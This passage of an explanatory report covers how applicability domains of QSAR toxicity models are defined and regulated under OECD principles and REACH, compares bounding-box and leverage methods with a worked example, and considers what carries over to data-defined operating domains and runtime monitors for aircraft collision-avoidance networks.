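5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible, such as a known reaction that explains the harm.

The framework does not prescribe how to compute the domain, because several methods are valid. The definition need only be detailed enough for an assessor to tell whether a given substance falls within the domain. Developers can also list limitations that the computation misses. In one of the OECD's examples, the domain consists of ranges of physical and chemical properties, but the model's description restricts it to certain classes of organic chemicals. A chemical from another class is outside the domain even if all its values are within those ranges.

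Experience with the 2004 principles showed that a valid model can still give an unacceptable prediction. The framework therefore adds four checks on each prediction: that the input is correct, that the substance is inside the domain, that the prediction is reliable, and that the result suits the regulatory purpose. If a substance is clearly outside the domain, assessors should normally disregard the prediction, with exceptions such as substances that nobody can test. Near the boundary, the decision depends on the reliability check, in which assessors look at how well the model does on similar chemicals with known results, whether the prediction fits what chemists know about the mechanism, and whether independent models agree. New measurements can support a prediction even outside the domain if they show that the model works well on similar chemicals.

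The OECD also notes that developers can generally improve a model's performance by narrowing its domain, as engineers can with an ODD. Like EASA, it wants the test data to be independent of the training data. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024) adds a standard format for reporting results that combine several predictions.

In the EU, the condition about the domain is law. Annex XI of REACH, the main EU regulation on chemicals, sets out when a company may replace a test with other evidence. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, a QSAR result may stand in for a test when four conditions hold:

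- The model has established scientific validity.
- "The substance falls within the applicability domain of the (Q)SAR model."
- The result is adequate for classifying and labelling the substance, for assessing its risk, or both.
- The company provides adequate and reliable documentation of the method.

A later amendment, also on EUR-Lex, rewrote the neighbouring rules on combining evidence and on grouping similar substances but left these four conditions unchanged. None of the conditions rules out a domain computed after the data were collected, and only one of them requires falling within the domain.

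REACH allows a QSAR result to indicate either the presence or the absence of a dangerous property. EU law on biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poison, has the same condition about the domain but is stricter about what a result may indicate. As quoted by ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, it allows a result to indicate "the presence, but not the absence" of a danger.

Enforcement depends partly on which fields companies must fill in. Answering companies' questions in March 2024, ECHA said that one valid prediction can be enough to fill a data gap. Its completeness check on submissions did not yet cover the new QSAR fields, although the agency might later make the applicability domain field compulsory.

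### Ranges and leverage

The simplest way to compute a domain is to take the lowest and highest value of each descriptor among the training chemicals. A new chemical is inside the domain if all its values fall within these ranges. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, point out that this "bounding box" ignores correlations between descriptors and cannot detect empty regions inside the ranges. Their comparison also covers convex hulls and density estimates, which have the same strengths and faults here as for operating data.

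Leverage takes correlation into account. It measures how far a chemical lies from the centre of the training data, and counts a step against the general trend as longer than a step along it:

h = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

Here x contains the new chemical's descriptors, and X is a table with one row for each training chemical. A common rule puts a chemical outside the domain if h exceeds

h* = 3(p + 1) / n

where p is the number of descriptors and n the number of training chemicals. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, which deals with the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS, combines leverage with a bounding box.

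Suppose a model has 90 training chemicals and two descriptors, size (s) and solubility in fat (f). The developers rescale both to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, after which every training value lies between −2 and 2. Large molecules in this set tend to dissolve in fat, and the correlation is 0.9. The leverage is then

h = (s² − 1.8 s f + f²) / (90 × 0.19)

and the threshold is 3 × 3 / 90 = 0.1.

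| New chemical | s | f | Bounding box | Leverage | Verdict by leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large, dissolves in fat | 1.5 | 1.5 | Inside | 0.026 | Inside |
| B: large, hardly dissolves in fat | 1.5 | −1.5 | Inside | 0.500 | Outside |
| C: larger and more soluble than any training chemical | 2.2 | 2.2 | Outside | 0.057 | Inside |
| D: average in both | 0 | 0 | Inside | 0 | Inside |

Chemical B has an unusual combination of ordinary values, like an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, and only leverage excludes it. Leverage accepts C, which is larger than any training chemical, because C continues the trend. Both methods accept D, but if the training chemicals form two clusters, one of small molecules and one of large ones, D could fall in the gap between them with no close neighbour. To detect this, developers need a method that measures the distance to the nearest training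 chemicals instead of to the centre of the training data.

### Accuracy inside and outside the domain

*ERβ-Score* (2026) provides a clear test of whether such a boundary separates good predictions from bad ones. The model predicts which molecules are active on an oestrogen receptor, as a step towards breast-cancer drugs. Although this is drug discovery rather than toxicity testing, the model also works from chemical structure and its domain is of the usual kind. Each molecule gets a score from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the five training molecules most like it. The domain's threshold is 0.24, the score below which 5% of the training molecules fall. The test was demanding because none of the 339 test molecules shared its core structure with a training molecule.

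| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Test molecules | 316 | 23 |
| Ranking of active above inactive molecules (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| F₁ score, which combines precision and recall (1 is perfect) | 0.82 | 0.29 |

Outside the domain, the model did no better than chance. Only 23 molecules were outside, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the gap between performance inside and outside the domain is wide.

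Other results need more caution. *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* (2026) used 740 training compounds and 40 descriptors, which gives a leverage threshold of 0.166. The typical error was 0.435 log units for the 199 test compounds inside the domain and 0.960 for the 13 outside, or factors of roughly 2.7 and 9. However, four of those 13 had acceptable leverage and counted as outside only because the model's errors on them were large. Sorting compounds by error guarantees some difference in error between the two groups, and developers cannot apply that criterion to a new chemical because its true value is unknown.

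The gap was much smaller in *Odor-Sight* (2026), a neural network that predicts whether molecules have a smell. The network was wrong on 35 of 380 compounds inside its domain (9.2%) and 6 of 40 outside (15%). Two fewer mistakes outside would have lowered the second figure to 10%. The developers defined the domain from the network's internal signals, and its usefulness depended on which layer they used. The signal from an intermediate layer ranked wrong predictions above right ones with a score of 0.738, while the signal from the final layer did no better than chance. Engineers building a runtime monitor from a network's internal signals face the same choice of layer.

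### Different methods, different domains

In the worked example, whether chemicals B and C fall inside the domain depends on the method, and the same happens with real data. *A Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship for Human Plasma Protein Binding* applied four methods to 42 test compounds. A version of the bounding box put three compounds outside the domain. Distance to the centre and comparison with the five nearest neighbours each put two outside, and comparison with the 25 nearest neighbours put one outside.

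Even a single method can draw different domains, depending on the threshold chosen. Sahigara and colleagues found no strict rules for setting distance thresholds, so they tried several on two models that predict how strongly chemicals build up in living things. One threshold was the distance from the centre to the farthest training compound, and others were multiples of an average distance. A chemical at 2.5 times the average distance is outside the domain if the threshold is twice the average, but inside if it is three times.

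Some developers combine several methods, often with a lenient rule. *GenoITS*, a tool for predicting damage to genes, counts a compound as inside its domain if any one of four methods accepts it. In the worked example, that rule would admit all four chemicals, including B. Requiring both of the example's methods to accept a chemical would admit only A and D. For an aircraft, the stricter rule is the obvious starting point, although it would produce more false alarms.

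Many developers define no domain, two decades after the OECD agreed on its principles. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* (2025) examined models that predict whether chemicals disrupt thyroid hormones. It found no explicit domain for 32 of them, about 37%, and called this "alarming". Developers have to follow the principle on domains only when they want a regulator to accept their predictions.

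### What carries over to vehicles and aircraft

The main weakness of the comparison with control systems is that toxicity predictions allow more time for review. A pilot may have to act on a VCAS advisory before anyone could review it, but a toxicity prediction has no effect until somebody reads it. The UK's Committee on Mutagenicity (COM) advises on chemicals that damage genes. Its *Guidance on the use of QSAR models to predict genotoxicity* describes how assessors generally weigh predictions together with experimental data and expert review. If doubts remain, someone can usually test the chemical.

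The number of decisions matters too. A chemist can look at each of the 23 molecules that fell outside the domain of *ERβ-Score*, which were 6.8% of the total. A monitor that checked once a second and rejected the same share would raise about 245 alarms an hour. Mistakes about chemicals are no less serious, since people could be exposed for years to a substance that a model had wrongly cleared, but there is time to find such mistakes.

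The separation between the domain and the question does carry over. Under REACH, the law specifies which properties matter and the company chooses which substance to sell, and neither depends on the model's training data. If the substance falls outside the domain, it is clear that the model doesn't cover it. A carmaker loses this check if it uses its recordings to define both the intended use and the domain.

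The rule for biocides would also suit a runtime monitor. A low affinity could count as a reason to warn the pilot or hand over control, but a high affinity would never count as evidence that the system's output is safe.

The OECD cites an international guideline on impurities in medicines that requires predictions from two kinds of model, one built on expert rules and one on statistics. Engineers could similarly accept an operating condition for an aircraft only if it satisfies both an ODD written by experts and one computed from data. Each ODD could then make up for some of the other's omissions, though not for a parameter missing from both.

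The tests of accuracy are also easy to reuse. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* describes sorting test chemicals into bands by their distance from the training data and measuring performance in each band. Bands with poor results show where new experiments would help most. DLR's researchers could group VCAS test encounters by affinity and check whether the network's output differs from its table more often where affinity is low. If not, affinity would be a poor guide to where the network can be trusted.

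The precedent of toxicity models applies best when engineers use a computed domain during development, for example to choose the next flight tests or to find where a dataset is sparse. They then have time to question an odd result, compare it with other evidence and collect more data. The precedent gives much less support to a monitor that must decide in flight, because chemicals regulators have never had to rely on a domain without a person reviewing the prediction before anyone acts on it.
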